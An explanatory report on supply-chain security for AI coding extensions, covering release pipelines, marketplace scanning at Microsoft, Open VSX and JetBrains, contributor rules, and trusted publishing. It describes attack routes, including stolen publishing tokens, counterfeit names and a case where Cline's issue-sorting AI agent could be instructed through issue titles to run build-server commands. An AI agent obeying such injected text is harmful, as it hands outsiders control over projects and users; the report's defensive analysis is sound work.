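# Supply-chain integrity of AI coding extensions: marketplace review, contribution rules and the withdrawal of compromised versions

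## How an AI coding extension reaches a developer's editor

An AI coding extension is an add-on that connects a code editor to a language model, which can then explain, write and change the developer's code. Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot are both available as extensions. Most such extensions are made for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free editor, and for VS Code forks, which are editors that other companies have built from its open-source code. Cursor and Windsurf are two of the best-known forks.

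An extension usually reaches developers through a source repository, an automated release pipeline and an online marketplace. After the first installation, new versions usually install automatically. Supply-chain integrity means that the code running on a developer's machine is what the extension's makers meant to release. Between 2025 and late 2026, attackers broke that integrity at more than one point in this process.

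### One release, from proposal to installation

Suppose an open-source assistant is at version 1.0.0 and an outside contributor has a fix for it. The project keeps its code in a source repository, which records every change and its author and is most often hosted on the code-hosting site GitHub. The contributor cannot write to the repository directly, so they open a pull request, a proposal to add the fix that shows the changed lines beside the old ones. A maintainer, someone with the right to change the code, reads the proposal, perhaps asks for corrections, and merges it into the project's code. A company that develops its extension in private follows much the same steps, but outsiders cannot see them.

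After code is merged, a build server turns it into something people can install. The server is a computer that runs a scripted list of steps whenever someone merges a change or marks a release. For an extension, those steps fetch the outside libraries it needs, compile the code and pack the result into a single .vsix file. Microsoft's *Publishing Extensions*, a guide for extension makers, recommends leaving out whatever the running extension does not need, such as the original TypeScript source files. The package that people install therefore tends to hold compiled code, which someone who has read the whole repository has not seen. The manifest, a file that describes the extension, can also name a script that runs every time anyone packages it, so a change to the repository can alter what the build server does as well as what the extension does.

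The extension is then uploaded to the marketplace under its publisher, the account whose name appears on the extension's page. The marketplace needs proof that a new version comes from that account, so the uploading program presents an access token, a long secret string used in place of a person's password. In Microsoft's guide, the publisher creates a token that can manage Marketplace content across "all accessible organizations", and an expiry date is optional. None of the guide's steps limits the token to a single extension. Anyone with a copy can upload new versions in the publisher's name for as long as the token works.

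The build server needs the token too, because it does the uploading. Microsoft (2026) published a sample pipeline for Visual Studio, its older and larger development program. One workflow sets the version number, then builds, packages and publishes the extension, taking the marketplace token from the project's stored secrets. A walkthrough from the Japanese company Classmethod applies the same pattern to a VS Code extension, with a single workflow that sends one package to two marketplaces using a separate token for each. According to the walkthrough, Microsoft's token was the biggest hurdle of the job, which may be one reason publishers keep a working token instead of replacing it often.

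Once the package arrives, the marketplace runs pre-publication checks, lists the new version and, in Microsoft's case, signs the file. A package signature is a value that the signer computes from the file's contents with a secret key; if anyone alters the file afterwards, the value no longer matches. According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, VS Code checks the signature at installation to confirm where the package came from and that it is intact. Microsoft signs the file at publication, so a valid signature proves only that the file has not changed since then. A malicious version that somebody uploads with a genuine token will also carry a valid signature.

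The last step happens on the developer's machine. Since version 1.97, VS Code has asked users to confirm that they trust a third-party publisher the first time they install one of its extensions. Confirming also covers the publishers of any other extensions installed with it, and VS Code automatically trusted the publishers of extensions a user already had. Users see no such prompt for version 1.1.0 of the assistant, because VS Code automatically updates installed extensions to the highest available version. The Eclipse Foundation (2024), which runs the other large registry, stresses that automatic updating is a feature of the editor. Its own registry cannot push updates, so a user who wants to stop them has to change the editor's settings.

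The contributor's fix reaches everyone who has the assistant, mostly without their noticing, and a bad version would spread the same way with little to slow it down. Cursor's *Extensions* help page describes an update delay, which stops the editor from installing a new version until it has been public for a set number of hours, but the default for teams is zero.

### What an extension can do once installed

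VS Code runs extensions in a separate process, the extension host, which has the same permissions as the editor. According to Microsoft, an extension can therefore read and write files on the machine, make network requests, start other programs and change the project's settings. In practice, this is close to everything the developer's user account can do.

*Developers Are Victims Too* (Edirimannage, Elvitigala and colleagues, 2024), a study of 52,880 extensions collected in 2023, traced extensions' broad access to the way Microsoft built VS Code. The process that draws the editor's window runs in a sandbox, which limits what the code inside it can touch, but the extension host does not. Android apps and Chrome extensions must get the user's permission before they use certain functions or data. VS Code had no equivalent, so an extension that formats code received the same access as one that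 needs to launch a debugger. The study found that no permission guarded several abilities, including running terminal commands, capturing credentials, and rewriting source code or its recorded history without the developer's knowledge.

Extensions are programs for Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and according to Microsoft's documentation they are kept out of the sandbox so that they have full Node.js support. Edirimannage and colleagues also suspected a commercial motive, since easy terms for extension makers help the editor's market share, and they thought a proper fix would require a complete redesign. The publisher-trust question, introduced after their study, lets users decide whom to trust, but they can't, for example, grant an extension file access and refuse it network access.

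An AI assistant formally has no more permissions than a colour theme, but people expect it to do more with them. It reads large parts of a project, runs commands to test or install things, and sends code over the network to a model provider. If a compromised version (a release of a legitimate extension that carries unauthorized code) does the same for an attacker, its activity is harder to tell from normal use than a theme's would be.

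An assistant also has to store credentials, either a key for the model provider's service or a token from the user's login. The security vendor LayerX reported that Cursor stored both kinds in a local database that any installed extension could open without a permission prompt. A malicious extension could pose as a harmless theme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys*. This is one vendor's finding about one editor, but VS Code extensions generally have unrestricted access to the user's files, so an assistant that writes its keys to an ordinary settings file exposes them to every other extension on the machine.

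### Microsoft's marketplace, Open VSX and the forks

Which marketplace supplies an extension depends on the editor. The terms of use for Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace allow users to install and use its offerings only in Visual Studio, VS Code, GitHub Codespaces, two versions of Azure DevOps, and the successors to these products (Microsoft, 2025). A fork of VS Code can run the same extensions because it inherits the extension interface, but it may not fetch them from the Marketplace. Red Hat's *Managing IDE extensions* cites these terms as the reason the company's cloud development product does not support Microsoft's store.

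The forks turned to Open VSX, an open-source extension registry run by the Eclipse Foundation, a Brussels-based non-profit that hosts several hundred open-source projects. The foundation's executive director, Mike Milinkovich, told Bressers (2026) that the registry began about six years earlier because two of the foundation's projects, Theia and Che, needed a source of extensions. Monthly downloads took five years to reach 50 million. After companies began building AI editors from VS Code's code and pointing them at Open VSX, downloads roughly doubled in a year, reached 300 million a month about three months later, and doubled again in about another three months.

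By the middle of 2026 Open VSX was delivering more than 600 million downloads a month, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Open VSX graduates to mature phase*. In April it held over 12,000 extensions from more than 8,000 publishers, as Loungou (2026), in *Eclipse Foundation Launches Open VSX Managed Registry*, reported; Milinkovich put the number of publishers at around 9,000 by June. The editors and platforms that depend on it include:

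- Cursor and Windsurf
- Kiro, from Amazon Web Services
- Antigravity, from Google
- IBM Bob
- VSCodium, a community build of VS Code
- Ona, a cloud development service formerly named Gitpod

Fewer than about twenty such adopters account for most of the use, Thabang Mashologu, the foundation's marketing chief, told Bressers. Milinkovich recalled that companies whose products relied on the registry first spoke to the foundation when they rang about an outage in the summer of 2025. One person was working on Open VSX then, and a year later the team had the equivalent of eight full-time staff. Milinkovich said that security work had been a greater burden than infrastructure as the registry grew. The largest users now pay for a guaranteed level of service, with Amazon Web Services, Google and Cursor as the first customers, while individual developers and open-source projects use the registry for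 free.

Editor companies can mirror the Open VSX registry or host their own, which the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX and software sovereignty in the era of AI-driven developer tools* presents as an advantage for tool vendors. Red Hat advises customers on isolated networks to keep a private registry with a hand-picked set of extensions. Cursor's editor sends searches and downloads through a proxy server that Cursor runs and uses to screen packages. A reply in the forum thread *Extension not searchable / stuck on old version in Cursor Marketplace* describes that marketplace as a mirror of Open VSX that synchronizes from time to time. The extension maker who started the thread complained that Cursor's search either missed the extension or showed an outdated version of it. At any given moment, Cursor's users may therefore see different extensions or versions from those on Open VSX. Cursor also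 replaces some extensions that exist only in Microsoft's store with builds from Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor.

An extension's identifier combines the publisher's name with the extension's name, and each registry decides separately who owns a publisher name. The same identifier can therefore refer to different code in the two registries, as Cursor warns its users. An imitator can look for names that the makers of a well-known tool registered with Microsoft but never claimed on Open VSX. The security company Koi noticed that AI editors were recommending extensions whose names were still free on Open VSX, and published empty placeholders under such names as a test. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* reports that over 1,000 developers installed them. Attackers have used the same method, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest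 Private Repo and CI Data* covers a batch of 77 such packages from the summer of 2026. Scripts and AI agents that install extensions by name make the problem worse, because nobody looks at the page before the download.

### Where a malicious change can enter

An attacker can compromise an AI coding extension at four points between the contributor and the editor: the source repository, the publishing credential, the registry and the copy that users receive.

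An attacker can get malicious code into the source repository by winning a maintainer's approval or by gaining the right to merge. The project's own build server then packages the code, the project's own token authorizes the upload, and the marketplace signs it like any other release. The attacker risks discovery, because the change is recorded in the project's history, where anyone with access to the repository can find it.

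An attacker who steals the publishing credential avoids that exposure. They build a package elsewhere, give it a higher version number and upload it without touching the repository, so even reviewers who read every pull request would see nothing wrong. Comparing the published package with a fresh build from the source could reveal the difference, but this is laborious for compiled code unless the project's builds come out identical each time.

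An attacker can also exploit the registry, and may not need the victim's secrets to do so. To publish a counterfeit extension that imitates a legitimate product, the attacker needs only a registry that accepts the copied name. A flaw in the registry's own software could do far more damage, because the registry acts for every publisher.

The last step is serving a copy to users. In October 2026, Cursor's marketplace distributed an altered build of the Claude Code extension. Anthropic had not developed that build, according to the company's notice as relayed by Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*. Even careful review by the extension's makers can't catch tampering at this point, because they reviewed a different file. The editor can still catch it by verifying a signature from an earlier step, and Cursor has an optional setting that lets enterprise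 teams require valid Open VSX signatures.

One attack can use more than one of these openings. Some projects let their build server run code from a pull request before anyone has approved it. If that code can read the publishing token, an outsider can copy the token without a maintainer merging the pull request, then use it to upload a compromised version under the publisher's name.

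## What the marketplaces say they check

A marketplace's pre-publication checks are the first thing that could stop an attacker from releasing a compromised version with a stolen token. Microsoft, the Eclipse Foundation and JetBrains (the maker of IntelliJ IDEA and other code editors) each describe their checks in public documents. These documents show what the operators intend to do, but they are poor evidence of how well the checks work, because an operator can count only the malicious uploads it caught.

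### Microsoft's malware scans

Microsoft scans each new extension or update that a publisher uploads with several antivirus engines, and does not make the version public until the result is clean. According to Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025), the engines include the technology behind its own Defender product, and this first scan is static, meaning they examine the files without running them.

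Antivirus engines are best at recognizing code that resembles known malware, and they may miss malware written for a single attack. Microsoft acknowledges that scanner databases can lag behind new malware, so it scans every package again shortly after publication and periodically rescans the whole Marketplace. These later scans can cut an attack short, but by then the version is already public and may be installed in some editors.

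According to the security vendor Datadog Security Labs, as the Marketplace's defences improved, attackers turned to obfuscation (rewriting code so that it is hard to read), payloads kept out of the package and fetched in stages by the extension, and code that waits before it acts. Static scans are weak against the first two. AI coding assistants are also difficult to check because they ship with written instructions that tell the model how to behave. An antivirus engine looks for malicious code and is unlikely to flag a harmful instruction in plain English.

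Microsoft also runs each incoming VS Code package in a clean virtual machine and watches what the extension does. This can catch an extension that hides its code well but misbehaves as soon as it starts. It would probably miss one that waits a few days or acts only when it finds a particular company's files or a stored login, which a clean machine doesn't have. The test would also show little about an assistant that does little until the user signs in to a model provider.

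According to Microsoft's documentation, an extension is published only after the antivirus scan, but the documentation does not require the sandbox run to come before publication. In the company's 2025 account, engineers check the packages that the sandbox flags before removing them, which suggests that an extension may already be public at that stage.

The process doesn't require a person to read every update. Security engineers look at a package if the rescan or the sandbox flags it, mainly to rule out false alarms, or if a user reports it. Microsoft's support team usually answers such reports within one business day. In 2025, up to June, users had reported over 100 extensions, and Microsoft had reviewed 136 for malicious code and removed 110. User reports therefore probably prompted a large share of the reviews. Relying on user reports is slow when a popular assistant is compromised, because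 somebody has to install the compromised version and notice something odd before an engineer looks at it.

### Secrets, names and download figures

Another scan looks for passwords, API keys and other secrets that publishers have packed into an extension by mistake. If it finds one, the Marketplace refuses the upload. Microsoft's packaging tool, vsce, checks earlier, on the publisher's machine, and stops if it finds secrets in .env files, where developers often keep keys for local use.

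Secret scanning matters for supply-chain integrity because the secret may be a publishing token. Anyone can download and unpack an extension, and a token left inside would let them upload the next version. The security company Wiz reported leaked publishing tokens to Microsoft. According to Wiz's *Dismantling a Critical Supply Chain Risk in VSCode Extension Marketplaces*, Microsoft revoked every leaked Marketplace token, notified the publishers several times, and searched all existing extensions as well as new ones for secrets. Scanning extensions does not help if an attacker copies the token from a build server or a developer's laptop.

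Microsoft protects extension names to guard against counterfeits. The Marketplace requires every extension to have a unique name and display name, and it automatically rejects names that people could easily mistake for those of a popular publisher. Microsoft gives Red Hat and GitHub Copilot as examples of protected names. In June 2025 it was also reviewing extensions that copied another extension's logo or source repository link. These measures don't stop a compromised version of a real extension, which is published from the real account under the real name.

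Finally, Microsoft monitors downloads and usage for unusual patterns, partly to catch publishers who inflate their popularity. These figures exist only after publication. A malicious update to an extension with a million users would also spread much like a legitimate one, so the download count alone would probably not reveal it.

### The verified-publisher badge and the package signature

The Marketplace shows a blue check mark beside some publishers' names. To get one, a publisher enters the address of a website it owns and adds a line of text to the domain's DNS settings, the public records that direct traffic to it. Only someone who controls the domain can do that. The address cannot be a subdomain of somebody else's site, such as a free project page on GitHub. The Marketplace team then reviews the request within five business days.

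To be verified, a publisher also needs at least six months of good standing on the Marketplace, which Microsoft described in 2025 as stricter than its earlier requirement. A publisher that changes its display name loses the verified badge, so it cannot keep the badge while taking someone else's name.

These conditions make the badge a reasonable defence against quick imitations, since an imitator would need a plausible domain and half a year without complaints. But Microsoft gives the badge to the publisher after checking its domain and record, and every later version carries it, whether or not anyone has read the code. An attacker with the publisher's token can therefore release a version under the publisher's name and badge. This happened on 18 May 2026, when someone uploaded a poisoned version of Nx Console, an extension for managing large code projects. The extension had 2.2 million installations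 and a verified badge, according to Silva's *The Wild West of VS Code extensions*, published by the security vendor Aikido. The Marketplace holds back anything its antivirus scan flags, so that version must have passed the scan.

The package signature has a similar limit, since Microsoft adds it to any package uploaded with a valid token. A signature made by the publisher would be a stronger guarantee if the publisher kept its signing key apart from its upload token, because a thief with only the token could not sign a package as the publisher.

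Microsoft's 2025 roadmap listed publisher signatures as a candidate for future investment. Microsoft would require them for its own extensions and offer other publishers tools and guidance. Even then, a malicious change that maintainers had merged by mistake would carry a genuine signature, because the publisher would sign it.

### What Microsoft changed after May 2026

Within days of the Nx Console release, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, confirmed that attackers had got in through a poisoned VS Code extension on an employee's machine. Since then, Microsoft's main changes have dealt with how fast new versions spread and who can upload them.

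The first came on 3 June 2026, in VS Code 1.123. The editor now waits two hours after a version is published before updating to it automatically, although users can still click to update at once. The delay gives Microsoft time to finish its second scan and act on anything it finds. According to the account Microsoft later cited, the poisoned Nx Console version was taken down within 36 minutes, so a two-hour wait would have protected people who relied on automatic updates.

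Two hours may well be too short to stop other attacks. InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* (2026) cites research in which a seven-day wait would have stopped eight of ten supply-chain attacks, and notes that pip, the installer for Python packages, lets teams block anything younger than seven days. The most popular comment in a Reddit discussion of the change also objected that people often discover such compromises days or weeks later. Another commenter replied that automated scanners start work as soon as a package appears and find most malicious packages. That is a fair defence of a short delay, but the commenter conceded that someone still has to confirm what the scanner flagged and that two hours is tight for this.

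The Hacker News (2026) reported that the delay does not apply to publishers Microsoft trusts, including Microsoft itself, GitHub and OpenAI. Their extensions still update immediately, so the delay does not protect users of GitHub's Copilot. InfoQ called this a strange choice, because accounts with enormous user bases are the most valuable to steal. Microsoft may reason that large companies guard their accounts better and that their urgent fixes should arrive quickly, but the theft of one of these accounts would do the most damage.

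Later that month, VS Code 1.125 made the delay adjustable, with a default of two hours, and stopped updating extensions that the user had disabled, according to NT Compatible. A Cursor user then asked for the same setting in the forum thread *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*. Cursor offers this protection to teams, but not by default.

The changes to publishing tokens took longer. Microsoft first tightened the rules at NuGet, its separate registry for .NET code packages. New publishing keys there last 30 days instead of 365 from 17 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft shortens NuGet API key lifetime to improve supply chain security* (2026). Microsoft cited the Nx Console compromise as an example of what a stolen long-lived credential can do. NuGet has also offered Trusted Publishing as an alternative to such keys since September 2025.

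The Visual Studio Marketplace got its own version of Trusted Publishing in the autumn of 2026. *Moving Visual Studio Extension Publishing to OIDC* (Kristensen, 2026) explains how it works for two Visual Studio extensions. Kristensen, a Microsoft employee, first registered a Marketplace policy naming the GitHub account, repository and workflow file allowed to publish. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity. The Marketplace compares the statement with the policy and, if they match, issues a credential that expires after 15 minutes. A policy for one repository does not authorize another, even under the same owner.

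This removes the long-lived token that an attacker could copy from the project's stored secrets and use weeks later on another machine. Kristensen warned that the workflow can still be compromised, and advised publishers never to run untrusted pull-request code in the job that publishes. If an attacker can change the workflow, or persuade a maintainer to merge bad code, the project's pipeline will obtain a valid credential and publish the result. An old token also remains a risk until the publisher revokes it.

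Microsoft is withdrawing at least the broadest tokens. In a ticket at MongoDB, a database company that publishes a VS Code extension, Rhys Howel noted that tokens with global scope would stop working for publishing in December 2026. Microsoft tells new publishers to create these tokens in its publishing guide. Howel cited Microsoft's recommendation to switch to Entra ID, its login service for organizations. Classmethod's walkthrough from July described that route as difficult in practice for someone publishing from GitHub with a personal account, so small projects had good reason to put off the move. Trusted Publishing should make the move easier.

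These measures limit the use of stolen credentials and slow the spread of a bad release, but none adds a new inspection of the package.

### Open VSX before and after early 2026

According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX*, the registry used to publish extensions first and rely mainly on reports to find problems. The foundation investigated reported extensions and removed them if necessary. It concluded that this could not keep up as uploads increased, and its small team could never have read every upload.

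The Eclipse Foundation hired outside contractors to build automated checks for Open VSX by 30 January 2026. Consultants from Yeeth Security helped with the design, and Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for security work on open-source software, supported the effort. The original scope, set out in the foundation's *Short-Term Security Improvements for Open VSX*, included malware scanning, a search for unexpected binaries (compiled programs rather than readable source code), and limits on fake downloads that make a new extension look popular. The first phase covered only new uploads. The foundation hoped to scan existing extensions later, so malicious ones already in the registry could remain there unexamined in the meantime.

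Under the new framework, an uploaded extension is stored but inactive, and nobody can download it until scanning ends. Koi's *Open Sesame* describes quick checks that run during the upload and can reject a package immediately, followed by slower scans. Koi also found that an early version of the scanner treated some failed scans as passes, a flaw the foundation fixed on 11 February 2026.

The foundation announced four functions for the framework:

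- It detects clear cases of one extension or publisher name imitating another.
- It flags credentials that a publisher has included by accident.
- It scans for known malicious patterns.
- It places suspicious uploads in quarantine, where a person can review them before publication.

The first three have much the same weaknesses as Microsoft's equivalents. A scan for known patterns will tend to miss new code, and a name check does not help when the attacker holds the real publisher's token. Quarantine may be the strongest measure, because a person decides before publication instead of after it, but it still depends on an automated check finding the upload suspicious. The foundation keeps some details of the checks private so that attackers cannot easily work around them, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how strict the checks are.

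The foundation planned to watch new uploads during February without blocking any, adjust the checks to reduce false alarms, and begin enforcement in March. It appears to have kept roughly to that schedule. The Eclipse Foundation's press release of 3 March, *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (2026), states that the registry "has introduced" the framework, including quarantine before publication. *The Eclipse Foundation Launches Open VSX Security Researcher Recognition Program* (Loungou, 2026) also lists pre-publication verification among the measures in place by 14 April. Enforcement probably began in March, but neither announcement gives the day on which the registry first blocked an upload.

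The new programme that Loungou announced gives researchers a defined way to report security flaws and rewards them with public credit, digital badges and small gifts instead of money. According to a case study from Alpha-Omega, administrators can now revoke a publisher's tokens as soon as they suspect a compromise, and the foundation monitors downloads for odd patterns. The study mentions Trusted Publishing only as a way for the foundation to release the registry's own software, not as a service for extension publishers. It credits the new system with catching bad content at the point of entry but gives no numbers, and Alpha-Omega has an interest in the work's success because it is a funder.

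The batch of 77 counterfeit extensions is some evidence against that claim. They appeared on Open VSX between 26 July and 1 August 2026, months after the name checks began, and the registry removed them on 3 August, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. A name check could miss such packages if it compares new names only with those already on Open VSX. Most of the 77 also did little more than send back the name of the computer they ran on, much as ordinary usage tracking does, so a scan for known malicious patterns would have had little to match.

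The one warning users had was a banner that Open VSX shows when it has not verified the publisher. Manifold Security, the security company that found the counterfeits, advised organizations to treat the banner as a reason to block automated installations. But verification is optional. According to Classmethod, a new publisher has to sign a publisher agreement, and the registry then creates the publisher's name at the first upload. Honest publishers can therefore carry the same banner as an imitator, and users who see it often may learn to ignore it.

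### JetBrains and manual review

JetBrains runs a marketplace for its own editors, where extensions are called plugins. Unlike the other two marketplaces, it commits in its approval guidelines to having staff manually review each plugin and each update before it becomes public, in addition to automated checks (JetBrains, 2023).

On its developer blog, JetBrains (2023) listed four steps for checking a plugin. The first three are automated checks during the upload, a program called Plugin Verifier that tests whether the plugin is compatible with JetBrains's editors, and further automatic tests. The fourth is manual review. If the reviewer finds a breach of the guidelines, JetBrains contacts the developer and asks for changes, according to its *Publishing and listing your plugin*.

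In the first version of its guidelines, JetBrains (2019) wrote that review normally took two business days, without guaranteeing it. The current version, in force since August 2023, drops that figure and ties the wait to staff availability. Some developers find the wait frustrating. In the support thread *Getting rid of "JetBrains is reviewing this update"*, a plugin maker asked how to get updates published faster.

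JetBrains's official reply in that thread describes the manual step in more detail. A reviewer first looks at the Plugin Verifier results, then checks that the plugin's details still meet the approval criteria. Reviewers sometimes find unacceptable changes to the description or images. Updates generally get less strict checks than new plugins, and the company hopes to automate more of the process.

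So a person does look at every update, but the routine in that reply centres on compatibility and the plugin's presentation. A reviewer who follows it could approve an update with credential-stealing code hidden in its compiled files, provided that the plugin still works and its page looks normal. A compromised version arrives as an update to a plugin that people already trust, so this threat calls for stricter checks on updates than on new plugins. The company does the opposite, which is understandable given how many updates there are and how well it knows the publishers.

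JetBrains' *Busy Plugin Developers Newsletter* (2026) later announced a new clause in the approval criteria that forbids plugins from interfering with the intended behaviour of JetBrains products, including their licensing, subscription and trial mechanisms. A plugin that disabled the editor's defences would presumably break this rule, but the examples JetBrains gave are about protecting its sales.

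The wait for approval may protect users more than the inspection does. An attacker with a stolen JetBrains credential cannot put a malicious update on users' machines within minutes, because the update waits in a queue until somebody approves it. During that time the real publisher may notice a release it did not make. Any fixed delay, whether a person or a timer imposes it, also delays legitimate security fixes.

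### The three sets of rules compared

| | Visual Studio Marketplace | Open VSX | JetBrains Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks before release | Several antivirus engines, secret scanning and name protection | Since early 2026: similar names, leaked secrets and known malicious patterns | Upload checks, compatibility checks and automatic tests |
| When a person looks | After a rescan or sandbox run flags a package, or after a user's report | When a check sends an upload to quarantine, or after a report | Before every release, with less strict checks for updates |
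| Wait before users get an update | Until the antivirus scan is clean; VS Code then waits two hours by default, except for some large publishers | Until scanning ends, or longer in quarantine; the editor decides when to install | Until a reviewer approves it, with no guaranteed time |
| Checks on the publisher | Optional badge: control of a domain and six months of good standing | Signed agreement; verification is optional | Asks individual developers to use their real names |
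| What could still pass | New or obfuscated code, payloads fetched later, harmful text instructions | The same, plus names that the real publisher registered only with Microsoft | Malicious code in an update that stays compatible and has an acceptable page |

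## What open-source AI tools require of contributors and releases

A marketplace receives a finished package and cannot tell whether the maintainers meant to release everything in it. Whether they did depends on how the project accepts code and who can publish its versions. Many AI coding tools are open source, so anyone can read their contribution guides, the repository files that explain how outsiders can propose a change.

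A careless or hostile contributor can ignore the rules in a contribution guide, but repository settings are harder to bypass. For example, maintainers can set GitHub to block a merge until someone approves it.

### What the guides ask for

Amazon keeps the code of its assistant, Amazon Q, in the public AWS Toolkit repository. Smaller companies developed the assistants Cline and Continue as open-source editor extensions. Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex both run in a terminal, and Codex also comes as an editor extension. All five projects have accepted outside code at some time, on broadly similar terms.

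Most projects ask contributors to discuss a change before writing code. In its March 2026 guide, Cline told contributors to open an issue (a public discussion thread) and wait for the maintainers to approve the idea, except for small fixes. Continue asked both its own team and outside contributors to open an issue or comment on an existing one first. AWS asked for an issue only before significant work. Google has the strictest rule. According to its *How to contribute*, the project automatically closes any pull request that has no linked issue.

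The companies adopted these rules mainly to save work. In a post about its growing backlog, Cline said that contributors had already written the code before anyone discussed whether it made sense, so major corrections took both sides twice as long. An issue requirement keeps out unwanted features, but it would do little to stop an attacker, who can pick a bug that the maintainers want fixed and hide malicious code in the fix.

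Cline and Continue expect new tests for new features, and Google has contributors run every test and style check before they submit. Google and Continue also require a contributor licence agreement, a contract that lets the project use and redistribute the code. Continue's contributors sign by posting a set sentence on the pull request, which a bot records. Cline treats a submission as consent to its Apache 2.0 licence, and by late 2025 AWS's pull request form had contributors confirm that they were contributing under the same licence. Tests show whether the program still works but can miss malicious code, and someone with a throwaway account can sign a licence agreement as easily as anyone else.

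Human review is the requirement most likely to stop a malicious change. Google requires it for every submission, including those from project members. It also offers reviewers a script that downloads a proposed change, installs its dependencies, builds it and starts an AI review. Google warns that reviewers must first verify that the code is safe to run and does not steal data. A reviewer who skips that step could run an attacker's code on their own computer.

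Only some projects have rules for AI-written changes. The guides from AWS (2024), Continue (2025) and Cline (2026) have none. Google refers contributors to a file of instructions for AI-assisted work but sets no separate standard for the result. The maintainers of Auto Claude, an open-source program that runs coding agents, welcome AI-built pull requests and say it would be odd for such a project not to. They also report that some of these pull requests broke working features.

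Under an early version of OpenAI's *Contributing*, the guide for Codex, the company generally accepted only bug fixes from outside contributors. By January 2026 it was closing every pull request that its team had not invited, because it said the earlier arrangement "did not scale well". Under the September 2026 version, OpenAI accepts no external code and asks for bug reports and analysis instead. It argues that reviewing and reworking an outside change can take longer than writing the fix, especially with Codex to do the writing. OpenAI's stated reason is workload, not security, but the policy also removes one way for attackers to get code into Codex, though they can still target employees' accounts or the release pipeline.

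OpenAI and Cline both ask people to report security flaws privately instead of in a public issue, which helps only if someone reads the reports. On 1 January 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan privately told Cline about a flaw in its build automation. According to the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline did not act until Khan published the finding on 9 February. Cline then began setting up a formal process with response deadlines.

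### Who may publish a release

The guides cover releases in much less detail. At Cline, a bot opens a pull request that raises the version number, and merging it publishes a release. At Continue, someone added a version tag, which labels a particular state of the code, to the main branch, and the build server then built and released the extension. Neither guide specifies who may merge that pull request or create that tag, or whether a second person must approve. Google lists the commands for publishing Gemini CLI by hand from a local build but doesn't specify who may use them.

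| Tool | Outside code | Licence terms | What the guide has on releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q (AWS Toolkit) | Yes; issue first for significant work | Contributor confirms Apache 2.0 | Build server publishes test packages on GitHub from the newest code |
| Cline | Yes; approved issue first, except for small fixes | Submitting counts as consent to Apache 2.0 | Merging the version pull request publishes |
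| Continue (until it closed) | Yes; issue or comment first | Signed agreement | Creating a version tag publishes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes; linked issue or automatic closure | Signed agreement | Internal package for each change; commands for manual publishing |
| Codex | No | Not needed | Nothing |

On GitHub, only people with write access to a repository can merge a pull request or create a tag in it. But a company may give that access to dozens of employees, and if the settings let any of them start a release alone, an attacker needs to take over only one account.

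### Settings that enforce the rules

Required review blocks a merge into the main branch on GitHub until a set number of people with write access have approved the change. The author's own approval does not count. Maintainers can also set GitHub to cancel earlier approvals when the author adds new code. Without that option, a contributor could get a harmless change approved and then add harmful code before the merge. Administrators may be able to bypass the rule, depending on its settings.

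Ecosyste.ms, a public index of open-source projects, lists an automated security check of the Codex repository from October 2025. The check found approvals for 29 of 30 recent changes and scored the repository 9 out of 10 for code review and 5.2 overall. The one unapproved change suggests that review was either a habit or a rule that somebody could bypass. Even when every change is reviewed, a reviewer can miss a few bad lines in a long change.

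Testing a pull request means running its code, usually on the build server. AWS's 2024 guide describes an AWS CodeBuild job that runs all tests on every pull request. A year later, an attacker got a malicious change into Amazon Q, and Amazon then replaced the exposed credentials. GitHub can hold a pull request's test run until a maintainer approves it. By default, it does this only for first-time contributors, so once a project has accepted someone's spelling correction, that person's later code can run without approval.

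GitHub normally withholds stored secrets from workflows run from an outsider's copy of the repository. But one type of workflow, which projects use to label or comment on pull requests, runs with the project's own privileges and without waiting for approval. This is dangerous if the workflow also runs the proposed code. Outsiders can also reach the build server through an AI agent. At Cline, an agent that sorted new issues could run commands on the server, so any GitHub user could try to instruct it through an issue title. Rizwan described this as equivalent to letting every GitHub user run commands there.

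Narrowly scoped tokens limit the damage when an attacker gets code running. GitHub gives every run a temporary token, which the project can restrict, for example to read-only access to the code. Maintainers can also give the publishing token only to the job that uploads the package. Cline's issue-sorting job had read-only access to the code, but it shared a cache (files stored to speed up later builds) with the nightly release job, which had the publishing secrets. An attacker could still plant files in the cache for the release job to run. Cline has since stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials.

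Release approval requires a person to approve each release before it is uploaded. The project stores its publishing secrets in a GitHub environment and names one or more reviewers for it. When a release job starts, GitHub withholds the secrets until a reviewer approves, and the project can bar people from approving releases they started themselves. probe-rs, a toolkit for programming and debugging small embedded chips, requires a reviewer for releases of its VS Code extension and restricts which version tags can start one. Nx also adopted release approval after the attack on its extension.

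The protection depends on the reviewer's attention, because GitHub asks them to approve or reject a job without showing what is in the finished package. Manual publishing also bypasses it. In an emergency, probe-rs lets a maintainer publish from their own machine with a personal token, but anyone who stole such a token could do the same.

### Trusted publishing and provenance

Trusted publishing, which Kristensen used for two Visual Studio extensions, replaces the stored token with a short-lived credential for one named workflow. The workflow authenticates through the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard. According to Private Packagist's *Trusted Publishing for artifact packages*, the Open Source Security Foundation defined the approach, and the main Python and Ruby package registries use it. npm, the largest JavaScript registry, made it generally available in July 2025 for workflows on GitHub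 and GitLab.

Because anyone who can edit or start the trusted workflow can publish, trusted publishing works best together with release approval.

Provenance is a signed record of the repository, commit and workflow run that produced a package. npm creates it automatically for packages that use trusted publishing, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). If an attacker builds a package on their own computer and uploads it, the record is missing or names the wrong source. Users benefit only if they or their tools check the record.

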